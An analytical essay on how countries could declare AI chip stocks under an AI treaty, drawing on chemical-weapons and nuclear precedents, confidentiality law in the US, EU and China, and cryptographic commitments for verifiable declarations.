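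The OPCW had scheduled inspections of American plants for 1999, but moved some of them to other countries when the United States didn't file its declaration. The Arms Control Association reports that this caused resentment. Italy, China, France and Germany were among the countries that threatened to stop inspections on their own territory until the United States filed, according to Smithson. All four had reason to care, because together with Japan they had 71% of the inspectable plants that handled Schedule 2 chemicals.

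The OPCW also limited its industry inspections to cope with the delay, and Bustani wanted to reconsider these "artificial limitations" once the American declaration arrived. Industry inspections fell from 94 in 1998 to 80 in 1999, then rose to 140 in 2000. The American filing explains only part of that rise, because 48 of the 140 inspections were at a class of plant that the OPCW couldn't inspect until May 2000.

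Smithson warned that other governments could use the American gap as an excuse to omit information from their own declarations. She reported that several had apparently filed incomplete or inaccurate declarations, though this doesn't show that they were copying the United States.

The United States could easily repeat this delay under an AI treaty, since it no longer requires regular reports on clusters. The safest course would be to require every country with a large stock of chips to pass its implementing law and file a trial declaration before the treaty takes effect. That might delay the treaty by a year or two, but it would stop the United States, the biggest owner of AI chips, from demanding inspections abroad before declaring its own chips.

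### Reports under Resolution 1540

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 gives evidence on reporting by countries that never chose to take on the duty. The Council adopted it in April 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. It requires all UN members to outlaw such groups' attempts to get these weapons, to secure and account for related materials, and to control exports. It also called on each country to report within six months on what it had done or planned to do. Such a report is easier to prepare than an inventory, because a government can mostly describe its own laws.

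Two years later, 129 countries had reported and 62 had not. By the 2022 review, 185 of 193 had reported. The eight that had still never reported after 18 years included North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.

Some countries' first reports were also only a page or two long and said mainly that they had no such weapons, without explaining how they would stop smugglers from shipping materials through their ports. The Council's 1540 Committee therefore keeps a "matrix" for each country, a table of the resolution's requirements. Its experts fill in the laws and enforcement measures that they can find in the country's reports and in public sources such as published legislation. The Committee doesn't treat the matrix as a verdict on compliance, and a law listed there may never have been enforced.

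The 2022 review found progress since the previous review in 2016, but full implementation was still a long-term task. The Council extended the Committee's mandate to November 2032 and asked for another full review before December 2027.

An AI treaty body could prepare similar matrices before the first declarations were due. These would show which governments had no legal power to question chip owners, even if those governments never answered the body's letters, but couldn't show how many chips a country had.

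### Why governments don't file, and what help achieves

When a state files no declaration, the treaty body cannot tell from that alone whether the government has no law, no staff, no relevant industry or no intention of complying. It needs to know the reason because each one calls for a different response.

Drafting is rarely the main obstacle to passing a law. Of the 27 countries that had reported no law under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 25 had told the OPCW about a draft. Some drafts had been stuck for years, and the Gambia, the Niger and Somalia had given up on theirs and planned to start again. The OPCW's explanations include more urgent business, elections that bring in politicians who have never heard of the issue, and ministries that don't agree or don't talk to each other. Only a few countries said they lacked the expertise to write the text. Giving governments a model law to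 copy and adapt saves drafting time but doesn't get the bill onto a parliament's agenda.

Staff turnover can also interrupt reporting, even after a law has passed. If the one official who understands the forms leaves, the successor may not know what the country declared the previous year. The OPCW's online system for reports on national laws keeps earlier answers, so a new official can start from those. In 2025, 40% of submissions came through the system.

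Small governments also get tired of reporting. The same few diplomats may have to answer the OPCW, the 1540 Committee and the Security Council's counter-terrorism committee, which all ask about laws and border controls. But this fatigue doesn't have to worsen every year, as replies to the OPCW's questionnaire rose from 53 in 2015 to 136 in 2025. The OPCW thinks its reminders and other outreach may explain the increase.

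The results of legal assistance have been modest. In the year to July 2025, the OPCW commented on legal texts from six countries, held two forums where governments reviewed their own laws, and briefed four senior decision-makers from a country that needed to pass a bill. It also arranged talks on five new partnerships between national authorities. The number of countries with laws covering all the initial measures rose by two that year, with the addition of the Philippines and Samoa. The OPCW says that closer contact with Pacific governments contributed to Samoa's update. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many countries would have passed laws without help. The 1540 Committee mostly matches governments that ask for help with others that offer it, so its results depend on what donors will pay for.

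None of this works on a government that doesn't want to file. The treaty body can't be sure why a government missed a deadline, but it can consider how much computing hardware the country has and whether its civil service is able to file. A poor country with no known data centres should get a phone call and an offer of help. If a country with a million AI chips and a capable civil service misses the deadline, other members should demand an explanation and, if the treaty allows, an inspection.

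### Small countries with large foreign-owned sites

Missing laws may mostly be a smaller problem for AI than for chemicals. A country with no AI data centres can't hide much by failing to file. The first declarations that matter would come from the few countries where most of the chips are located, and their governments can afford a registry. The American case is the more worrying precedent, because a single capable country disrupted inspections for everyone else. An AI treaty body should therefore report what share of the world's estimated computing power the declarations cover, as well as how many countries have filed.

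The exception is a small country that hosts a very large site. A foreign cloud company might build a 100 MW data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips in a country that had almost no AI chips before. At 40% of its FP16 speed, the site could perform 10^24 operations, the MIRI draft's limit for a training run, in under five hours. The country's national authority might consist of one foreign ministry official who also handles chemical declarations.

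Countries likely to host data centres vary in how fully they have implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates report laws covering all the initial measures, while Iceland, a rich country with cheap electricity, reports laws covering only some. Even the Emirates, which declared its 2024 activities on time, had not filed for 2025 by the deadline.

Counting the chips would be fairly easy in such a country, because one company could supply the whole list. The government could make reporting a condition of the building permit or the electricity contract, which would probably be quicker than passing a general law. It would still need the right to bring in inspectors, and a general law before smaller owners arrived.

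Checking the list would be harder, because one official can't verify 40,000 serial numbers and the government may not want to upset a company that provides much of its tax revenue. The treaty body could inspect these sites in their first year and compare the company's list with the chipmaker's delivery records. Several small hosts could also share a regional office, much as the European Commission keeps nuclear accounts for EU members.

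The treaty body could also ask the owner's home government for its figures as a cross-check, but that government might be willing to let one of its companies keep an undeclared cluster abroad. Governments that export chips have stronger leverage because they could refuse to license a large shipment until the host country had a working registry and had agreed to inspections. Refusing a license would not affect chips already in the country, so the sites that hold them should be the first to receive help and inspectors.

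## Laws that restrict passing company data abroad

Even with an accurate chip count and a staffed national office, a government may find that its own law forbids it to file the result. Companies usually give governments commercial data under a promise of secrecy, and few of those promises allow onward transfer, in which the government passes the data to an international body. Suppose the invented data centre has told an American agency that it holds 10,000 H100s and given its address. Whether the State Department could declare those two facts would depend on which agency had asked and under which law.

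### The Defense Production Act

Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act would apply to company data that BIS requested under the power it used for its 2024 AI survey. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, protects information that the President deems confidential or that a company asks the government to treat as confidential. Officials may disclose such information only if the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces up to $10,000 in fines, a year in prison, or both. Every cluster report required by the rule BIS proposed in 2024 would have had this protection, according to the Federal Register.

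A treaty filing could probably meet the test. A president could argue that if the United States left its companies' clusters out of the filing, other members would stop admitting inspectors, and the United States would learn less about clusters in China. This fear is realistic, because four countries threatened to halt chemical inspections when the American declaration was late. The argument is a little harder to make because the Act's definition of "national defense", though broad, doesn't mention arms control. Still, a court would be unlikely to overrule a president on such a question.

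The bigger problem is that a president who disliked the treaty could block the exception by declining to make the finding, and the United States would then be unable to declare the data it held. The section also doesn't specify whether one finding could cover every report or whether the President would have to make a new one each year.

Section 705 also limits what BIS can collect. The information has to serve the administration or enforcement of the Act, so a survey run only to fill in a treaty form might not qualify. BIS must also first establish that no other responsible agency has adequate data. If EIA, the energy statistics agency, had already asked for chip counts, a company could object to answering twice, though BIS could reply that it wasn't allowed to see EIA's answers.

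### Statistical confidentiality

EIA plans to collect Form EIA-872, its proposed survey of data centres, under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) of 2018, which is much stricter than section 705(d). An agency that collects data under a CIPSEA pledge may use it only for statistical purposes, and the President cannot waive this rule. An employee who knowingly discloses the data to someone not entitled to see it commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

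The U.S. Congress' *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002* (2002), an earlier version of the law, defines a statistical purpose as describing, estimating or analysing groups without identifying their members. It classes regulation, law enforcement and release under the Freedom of Information Act as non-statistical purposes. A treaty declaration could not count as statistical, because it identifies each facility so that inspectors can decide which to visit.

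Deleting the companies' names wouldn't make the data anonymous, because the 2002 act treats data as identifiable if a reader could reasonably infer the respondent's identity, even indirectly. A rural county with a 100 MW data centre probably has only one, so its size and county would be enough to identify it. EIA could safely supply a national total but not a list of sites.

The main exception is for respondents who give informed consent, provided that the agency head approves and no other law forbids the disclosure. Big cloud companies might well consent. But even if 95% of EIA's expected 1,400 respondents consented, the declaration would still omit 70, and a company hiding a cluster would have a strong reason to refuse.

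EIA decides survey by survey whether to make the CIPSEA pledge. In a presentation on the law, it listed two other categories: data that it keeps confidential but may use for other purposes, and data that it can publish. Under older terms, EIA could pass companies' answers to the Justice Department or any other federal agency for official use, including law enforcement. EIA has already put its survey of commercial buildings, the survey most similar to the new form, under CIPSEA.

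A statistical agency must warn the public in advance if it may use data for non-statistical purposes, so the choice to allow such uses has to come before the first form goes out. EIA's *2018 cipsea report* includes the standard pledge to companies that their information "will be used for statistical purposes only". EIA couldn't reinterpret that pledge after 1,400 companies had answered.

There are good reasons to keep the pledge and collect treaty data separately. When it passed the law, Congress found that declining trust makes statistics less accurate and less complete. Industry opposition can also end a survey. In February 2024, EIA began an emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners' energy use. The Texas Blockchain Council sued, complaining that EIA had skipped a full review and that some questions targeted proprietary data. EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy any answers already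 received, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

A separate form would also be cheap. EIA estimates that Form EIA-872 costs respondents a total of $1,158,268 a year, or about $830 each, according to Voltgrid News. A second form of the same length, under a law that allowed the data to be passed abroad, would cost companies about the same.

EIA's survey answers could still help test the registry. Estimating the size of a group is a statistical purpose, so EIA could match its survey against the registry and estimate how many facilities were on neither list. It could give the national authority that number but not the names of the facilities that only the survey had found. Foreign inspectors probably couldn't do the matching themselves, because people who want to use EIA's confidential data at its headquarters must affirm that they are US citizens, according to PRIA's *EIA Invites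 Input on Securing Sensitive Energy Data*, a summary of a government notice.

### Professional secrecy and trade secrets in the EU

The EU's data-centre database has a similar restriction. Article 5(5) of the European Commission's 2024 regulation, as originally adopted, requires the Commission and national governments to keep all information on individual data centres confidential, with no exception for international bodies. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union adds a general duty of professional secrecy, which forbids EU officials to disclose confidential information about companies, even after they leave their jobs.

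Trade-secret law is less of an obstacle. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive protects secret information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A private cluster's chip count could easily qualify. But the directive allows EU or national laws that let authorities disclose what businesses have submitted to them, so a registry law could authorise the transfer. A member state could apparently also ask operators the same questions again under its own registry law, since Article 5(5) covers only what they report to the database.

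The EU rules also leave room for dispute about what the public may see. The Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to publish information about their data centres, except information protected by trade secret and confidentiality law. The introduction to the 2024 regulation repeats that operators should make their figures public, but Article 5(5) treats every figure in the database as commercially sensitive. A campaigner could fairly object that this extends the exception to facts that are unlikely to be trade secrets, such as the month in which a data centre opened. An operator could reply that power, floor area and data traffic together reveal how fast its business is growing.

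The regulation cites two EU laws on public access to documents and environmental information, both of which allow a strong public interest to outweigh commercial confidentiality. The environmental law also bars authorities from citing commercial confidentiality to refuse a request about emissions into the environment. A chip count isn't an emission, but someone might argue that data on the fuel burned in a site's generators is closely enough related to emissions for this rule to apply.

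In the United States, Vindman's proposed Data Center Oversight Act would have EIA publish facility-level information and require companies to state whether a site's owners had signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials, as Edwards reports. Such agreements matter to a registry too, because a local planning office that had signed one might refuse to tell the national authority about a new site.

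### China's data, statistics and secrecy laws

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. In serious cases, a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) and lose its business licence. The article may not apply to a treaty body, which is neither a court nor a police force, but a company would be rash to give serial numbers to a foreign inspector without asking the authorities first. The article also requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties that China has joined, which would help if the AI treaty were one of them.

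Article 21 requires ministries and regions to draw up catalogues of "important data", with tighter rules for "core data" that affects national security or vital parts of the economy. Article 31 subjects exports of important data to special rules, which generally require a government security assessment. If the industry ministry put chip inventories in its catalogue, a cloud company would need to pass an assessment before sending its inventory abroad. Article 38 requires officials to protect trade secrets they learn at work and forbids them only from passing these on unlawfully, so a new law could permit the transfer.

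The Statistics Law is closer to CIPSEA. Article 25 of its 2009 text forbids anyone to disclose survey data that could identify a single respondent, or to use it for anything but statistics. The article has no explicit exception for consent. The law's effect on a declaration would depend on how officials obtained the figures. It would cover companies' answers to an official statistical survey, but might not cover live data from the platforms that monitor computing centres.

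China's state-secrets law, revised in 2024, could cover the declaration as a whole. Its categories of secrets include defence, science and technology, and economic development. It also requires government bodies to guard data that becomes secret when combined. Officials could therefore treat a complete list of China's AI clusters as a state secret even if each cluster had appeared in a press release.

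These laws give Chinese officials many grounds for refusing to make a declaration, but they probably wouldn't stop a government that wanted to make one. China declared chemical plants and admitted inspectors in the 1990s, while earlier versions of its statistics and secrecy laws were in force. The harder problem is that other countries couldn't easily tell a real legal obstacle from an excuse.

### How American law sends chemical data to The Hague

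The United States avoided most of these problems for the Chemical Weapons Convention because Congress dealt with onward transfer in the implementing law of 1998. Section 404 requires the government to give companies' confidential information to the OPCW's staff and to other member states in accordance with the Convention. No official has to make a finding first, so a president who disliked the Convention could not lawfully hold back a plant's declaration by not making the finding. The law also limits what companies must report to the minimum that the OPCW needs.

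The same section exempts confidential business information from freedom-of-information requests. An official who wilfully leaks this information faces up to five years in prison. The section's rules also apply to OPCW employees. Congressional committees can ask for the data, and other agencies can use it to enforce any law.

The government may also disclose information more widely if it decides this is in the national interest. It must normally give the company 30 days' notice and, if the company objects, a hearing. Routine declarations don't need this notice. If they did, the notice period would take up half the time between a compute office receiving its forms on 31 January and filing its declaration on 31 March.

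The U.S. Code also lets a company sue the American government if an international inspector leaks its trade secrets, and the government may not claim sovereign immunity. If the company claims that the leak took its property, it must give a year's notice, during which the government seeks redress through diplomacy. The company then has to produce enough evidence to support a case, which the government must disprove. This burden of proof is generous to the company, and it needs to be, because a company could rarely prove on its own that an inspector, rather than a hacker or a former employee, had leaked its data.

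If an inspector's actions make the US government liable, it can try to recover the money from the inspector's home country and must sanction the inspector for at least ten years. Sanctions on a foreign government that knowingly helped with a leak last at least five years, although the President can waive them. An AI treaty should probably not copy these sanctions, since American threats against individual inspectors could make inspectors timid and lead other countries to make similar threats.

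### The 2022 ruling on ownership registers

A registry law must also specify what the public can see. On 22 November 2022, in *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers*, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a 2018 rule that required member states to give the public access to their registers of beneficial owners. The Court held that public access seriously interfered with owners' rights to privacy and data protection, and that the EU had not shown that it was strictly necessary for fighting money laundering. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public within days.

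The Court did not object to the authorities having access to the data, and it accepted that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in it. The ruling protects individuals, so it wouldn't by itself stop a government from publishing a company's chip count. But a compute registry that recorded everyone who held at least 5% of a chip owner would contain thousands of names, and an EU country could not safely publish them all. If the names were kept secret, outsiders such as Global Witness couldn't search them for errors.

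The EU's data-protection regulation also restricts transfers of personal data to international organisations, which could limit sending owners' names to a treaty body. It allows some transfers for important reasons of public interest, and a registry law could establish that the treaty serves such an interest. The simplest solution would be to send owners' names abroad only when an inspector needed them for a particular case.

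### Clauses for a compute-registry law

A legislature would need to pass these clauses before the national authority sent out its first form, since a promise of secrecy is hard to withdraw once companies have relied on it:

- The law names the treaty declaration as one purpose of the registry, and every form repeats this.
- The national authority must send the treaty body the fields that the treaty requires, without needing a finding from the president or a minister. It may send more only after giving the company notice and a chance to object.
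- This duty overrides other secrecy laws and private confidentiality agreements, but not promises that a statistics agency has already made.
- Facility entries and owners' names are exempt from public-records requests, while the authority publishes national totals.
- The definition of confidential information lists chip counts, serial numbers, network layouts and tenants' names, much as the chemical law lists chemical structures and plant designs.
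- Leaking an entry is a crime for officials and inspectors alike, and the government compensates companies for leaks by either.

The law must also specify whether other agencies can use an entry against the company that filed it. The chemical law allows them to do so to enforce any law. If a compute registry did the same, a company that had bought smuggled chips would probably leave them out to avoid reporting its own offence. Barring prosecutors from using the entries would make the registry more complete but would reward smugglers. A reasonable compromise would protect owners who declare their existing chips in the first round and let export-control officials use everything filed after that.

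## Declaring sensitive data to an international body

Even where the law lets a government send its registry abroad, companies and ministries may resist, because nobody can take the data back once a foreign official has read it.

Companies mainly fear losing trade secrets. Competitors could use exact chip counts to work out how large a model a company could train and how fast it is expanding, and they could use a list of tenants to decide which customers to pursue. Theft is a smaller but real concern, because an eight-chip H100 server cost about $250,000 in 2025 and a list of addresses would help thieves choose a building.

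Governments fear that a rival could use a complete list of their data centres to plan missile strikes, sabotage or cyberattacks, and could use the chip counts to estimate how much computing power their armed forces might have in a war. States have the same fear about nuclear weapons. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) noted that most were reluctant to declare even how many warheads they had.

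How much a declaration reveals depends on the site. Epoch AI has already located nearly half of the world's AI computing power from public sources, so the owners of those sites lose little by confirming an address. They would probably object more to declaring exact chip counts and serial numbers. For a secret military cluster, the address may be the most sensitive fact.

### Confidentiality under the Chemical Weapons Convention

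The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with these fears in OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. It tells the OPCW to ask for the minimum data it needs and to store the data, as far as possible, in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant. More detailed rules in OPCW (2017) sort confidential information into three levels:

- **Restricted:** disclosure would harm the interests of a state or company, or the Convention's credibility.
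- **Protected:** disclosure could cause substantial damage.
- **Highly Protected:** disclosure would cause serious damage, for example to national security or commercial secrecy.

The state that files a declaration chooses its confidentiality level. A list of a company's customers and how much each one bought might be Highly Protected, and a data centre's tenant list presumably would be too. A state is not allowed to use the levels to conceal a violation.

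OPCW employees see confidential data only if their work requires it, and for Highly Protected data they need written permission case by case. The OPCW records each time they open a confidential file. It gives a state 30 days' notice before it clears an employee to see data about that state's territory. Employees sign secrecy agreements that, under the Annex, last for five years after they leave.

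If a state alleges a breach of confidentiality, the OPCW's director-general has to investigate. Any unauthorised disclosure is a breach, even an accidental one that does no harm. The director-general can discipline current staff, and can censure former staff, bar them from working there again or take away financial benefits such as pension money. Prosecution is harder because staff have legal immunity. The director-general may waive that immunity only after a serious breach that caused damage and that investigators have traced to an individual. A commission of 20 people nominated by member states handles disputes between a state and the OPCW.

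The OPCW accepts no liability for leaks by its staff, so a company whose secrets leaked could not expect compensation from it. This makes the American law that lets companies sue their own government more important.

The Annex requires the OPCW to send each member's declarations, whatever their classification level, routinely to all the other members, so that each can judge whether the rest are complying. If an AI treaty had the same rule, an American cloud company would have to assume that Chinese officials would read its entry.

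### Recorded breaches at the OPCW

The OPCW recorded 14 breaches of confidentiality in 2022, 26 in 2023 and 23 in 2024 (OPCW, 2025). Its target for 2024 was no more than 14. About 4% of the breaches in 2023 and in 2024, or one a year, were in the most harmful category.

Member governments make mistakes too, for example by sending confidential files insecurely. The OPCW counted 25 such errors in 2023 and 10 in 2024, and credits the fall to training for national authorities. A compute treaty could offer the same training before its first declarations. The OPCW also reports continual, sophisticated cyberattacks on its staff, and it has been strengthening security at its headquarters since an intruder entered in December 2021.

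The best-documented leak came from inside the OPCW. Its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes two inspectors who had worked on the investigation of an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Against instructions, one asked university professors to help him analyse two gas cylinders. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public information, but it contained Highly Protected documents and images. He also showed his own assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. The other inspector kept discussing secret material with staff after he left the organisation.

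The first inspector's assessment appeared on a website in May 2019, and critics used it to attack the OPCW's findings. Outside investigators interviewed 29 people but couldn't establish who had leaked it. The OPCW judged that the two men's breaches were deliberate and serious.

Both men had signed secrecy agreements, and the need-to-know rule did little to stop someone who already had the files. An AI inspector might also leak data because they believed the treaty body was ignoring evidence. A confidential way to challenge findings would give that inspector an alternative. The treaty body can also limit the damage from a leak by holding less data.

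### The stricter nuclear rule

The IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, shares much less with other governments. Its safeguards rules, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), forbid it to pass what it learns in a country to any other state. Its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can receive specific information, but only as far as safeguards require. A country can also keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors may study it.

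In its report on 2015, the IAEA (2016) said that 700 staff had completed training in handling safeguards information and that all its servers were kept in a highly secure data centre, with a second as backup. The report doesn't include a count of breaches, so it can't show whether the IAEA keeps secrets better than the OPCW.

An AI treaty should probably follow the nuclear rule for chip counts and serial numbers, although governments would then have to trust the treaty body's conclusions without seeing the evidence. The United States and China may not trust any international body to draw those conclusions, or even to hold their secrets, in which case they could start by declaring less.

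### Regional totals

A country could add up its chips by region and file only the totals. This protects owners well where a region has several of similar size, and badly where one owner dominates. Suppose a country has two regions:

| Region | Chips held by each operator | Declared total |
|---|---|---|
| East | 14,000; 12,000; 11,000; 9,000; 8,000; 6,000 | 60,000 |
| West | 50,000; 1,200; 800 | 52,000 |

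The second-largest operator in the West can subtract its own 1,200 chips from the total and conclude that the largest operator has at most 50,800, which is within 1.6% of the actual number. In the East, the same subtraction gives an upper limit of 48,000 chips for the largest operator, more than three times the actual number.

Statistics offices test for this problem before they publish a total. One common test calculates how closely the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest:

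margin of error = (total − largest − second largest) ÷ largest

The West's margin is 800 ÷ 50,000, or 1.6%. An office that required a margin of at least 10% would withhold the West's total. It would also have to withhold either the national total of 112,000 or the East's total of 60,000, since anyone who had both could subtract one from the other to recover the West's.

Comparing totals from year to year can also reveal what individual sites hold. If the West's declared total rises by about 40,000 chips to 92,000 the following year, and satellite images show only one new data centre, that building probably holds about 40,000 chips. In a small country with a single large foreign-owned site, even the national total reveals what the site contains.

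The country could declare a range instead, such as 50,000 to 100,000 chips, but a range that wide could hide a cluster of 50,000 chips. Inspectors would still have no addresses to visit, whatever the format.

### Site lists first, chip details later

Under staged disclosure, a country files a list of sites at the start and gives the details of each site's chips only when inspectors visit. Chemical weapons inspections already work partly this way. The OPCW's rules let a plant keep its most sensitive papers, such as site plans and customer lists, on site and show them to inspectors there. This prevents the papers from being stolen from the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague.

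The treaty body could use satellite images and building permits to look for data centres missing from the site list. To compare the country's chips with manufacturers' sales, it would need to visit every site or have the country also file a total for each chip model.

A list that stays with the operator is also easy to change. Suppose the hypothetical data centre has 10,000 chips when its country files. The day before an inspection, the operator moves 1,000 of them to a secret site and prints a new list of 9,000 serial numbers. The inspectors will find every chip on the new list. To prevent this, the country has to lock the list on the day it files, without handing it over.

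### Filing a fingerprint of the registry

A cryptographic commitment lets a country fix the contents of a declaration now and reveal them later. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposed using commitments for nuclear declarations. Its main example was North Korea, which didn't want to give the United States a list of targets before the two had reached an agreement.

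The method relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can feasibly recover a text from its fingerprint or find two texts with the same fingerprint.

For a compute registry, the steps would be:

1. The national authority writes an entry for each data centre and adds a long random value to it.
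2. It calculates the fingerprint of each entry.
3. It joins the fingerprints in pairs and calculates a fingerprint of each pair, then repeats this until only one is left.
4. It files that last fingerprint, the top hash, and keeps everything else.
5. When the treaty body wants to check a data centre, the authority hands over that entry, its random value and the few other fingerprints needed to recalculate the top hash.

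A toy example with four data centres shows the arithmetic. The "hash function" takes two numbers, adds the first to twice the second, squares the result, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. Each entry is just a chip count, but a real one would also include the address, owner and serial numbers.

| Data centre | Chips | Random value | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 417 | 740 |
| B | 4,000 | 862 | 762 |
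| C | 2,000 | 105 | 794 |
| D | 50,000 | 638 | 593 |

For A, the sum is 10,000 + 2 × 417 = 10,834, and dividing 10,834² by 997 leaves a remainder of 740. The authority combines A's 740 with B's 762 to get 119, and C's 794 with D's 593 to get 196. It then combines 119 and 196 to get 904, and files only that number.

A year later, the treaty body asks about D. The authority reveals D's 50,000 chips and random value of 638, along with C's fingerprint (794) and the combined fingerprint of A and B (119). The treaty body calculates D's fingerprint as 593, combines it with C's to get 196, and combines that with 119 to get 904, which matches the number on file. If the authority had claimed that D held only 40,000 chips, the result would have been 853.

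The toy function has only 499 possible results, so a cheat could quickly find another random value that gave 40,000 chips the same fingerprint. A modern hash function produces a 256-bit fingerprint. According to Philippe and colleagues, finding two texts with the same fingerprint would take about 2^128 attempts. At one attempt per operation, all the world's AI chips together would need about 500 million years.

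Older functions have turned out to be weaker than this. For example, researchers have produced two different PDF files with the same fingerprint under SHA-1. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each side choose a function it trusts and that the sides combine the two functions, so that the result is secure if either function is.

### Why each entry needs a random value

When the authority opened D's entry, it also had to hand over C's fingerprint. Without a random value, the treaty body could have worked out C's chip count by guessing. H100s mostly come in servers of eight, so there are only 25,000 likely counts up to 200,000 chips. A laptop could calculate the fingerprint of each in well under a second and find the match. The treaty body would also have had to guess the rest of the entry, but it might have known the address from satellite images.

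A random 256-bit value makes it infeasible to guess the count from its fingerprint, because each possible count then has about 10^77 possible fingerprints. The authority has to store these values carefully, since it can't open an entry without them.

Philippe and colleagues also have the inspectors supply a random number of their own for each entry. The country can't prepare the entry until it receives that number, so it can't file an old inventory as a new one.

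### What a matching fingerprint proves

A match proves that the entry hasn't changed since the country filed the top hash, but not that the entry was accurate. If D had 60,000 chips and its operator reported 50,000, the fingerprints would still match, and only inspectors who counted the chips could find the other 10,000.

A match also doesn't prove that the list is complete. The authority could have left out a fifth data centre, and no one could tell from the number 904. To help with this, Philippe and colleagues divide the country's map into a grid and give every square its own entry, including the empty ones. At their chosen resolution, a rectangle around North Korea has 151,200 squares, each roughly a mile across.

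If the treaty body suspects that a square contains a hidden cluster, it asks the country to open the entry for that square. Inspectors can wait for a scheduled visit if the entry lists the site, but they need a special inspection if the entry is empty. Any cluster they find in that case is proof of a false declaration. The country has to decide what to declare before it knows which of its sites its rivals have found, so it has a good reason to declare every site.

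The grid allows checks only on the squares somebody asks about, so the treaty body still needs satellite images, sales records and other sources to choose which squares to check. A treaty would also have to limit the number of requests, because otherwise a rival could have the whole map revealed one square at a time.

The order in which entries are opened also affects whether inspectors find false ones. Suppose 5 of a country's 100 entries are false. If inspectors open 20 at random and check the sites, they have a 68% chance of reaching at least one false entry. If the country chooses the order, it can leave those five until last. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests using public random-number generators to choose which missile silos a state must show to be empty. The same generators could choose data centres. Random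 selection doesn't help if a country refuses to open an entry, so the treaty should treat a refusal as a violation.

### Combining the options

Commitments also work with staged disclosure. Philippe and colleagues put a second fingerprint inside each entry, so a state can reveal a site's location first and its inventory later. A compute registry could use this second fingerprint for the serial numbers. The operator in the earlier example could then keep its list of 10,000 serial numbers on site, but couldn't replace it with a list of 9,000.

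The table compares what the treaty body could check under each option.

| What the country files | On filing | During an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Full declaration | Sites against satellite images; chips against sales and power | Chips against the list on file |
| Regional totals | Totals against sales and power | Nothing, without addresses |
| Site list, with chip details later | Sites against satellite images and permits | Chips against a list the operator may have changed |
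| Top hash only | Only that the country has filed | Chips against a list fixed on filing, at sites whose entries the country opens |
| Site list, national totals and top hash | Sites against satellite images; totals against sales | Chips against a list fixed on filing |

For commercial data centres, the last option looks best. Many of their addresses are already public, and the treaty body could start its checks at once without holding anyone's serial numbers. Classified sites could appear only in the top hash until both sides were ready for inspections. The early checks would miss these sites, but a hashed entry is still better than none, because the country can't alter it later.

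The treaty body would also want to know that the hidden entries add up to the declared national total. The country could show this with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces a checker that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, combine such proofs with commitments to show that a country is within its warhead limits. They want to avoid intrusive physical inspections, but for chips somebody would still have to visit the data centres, because the proof would be just as convincing if the entries were false.
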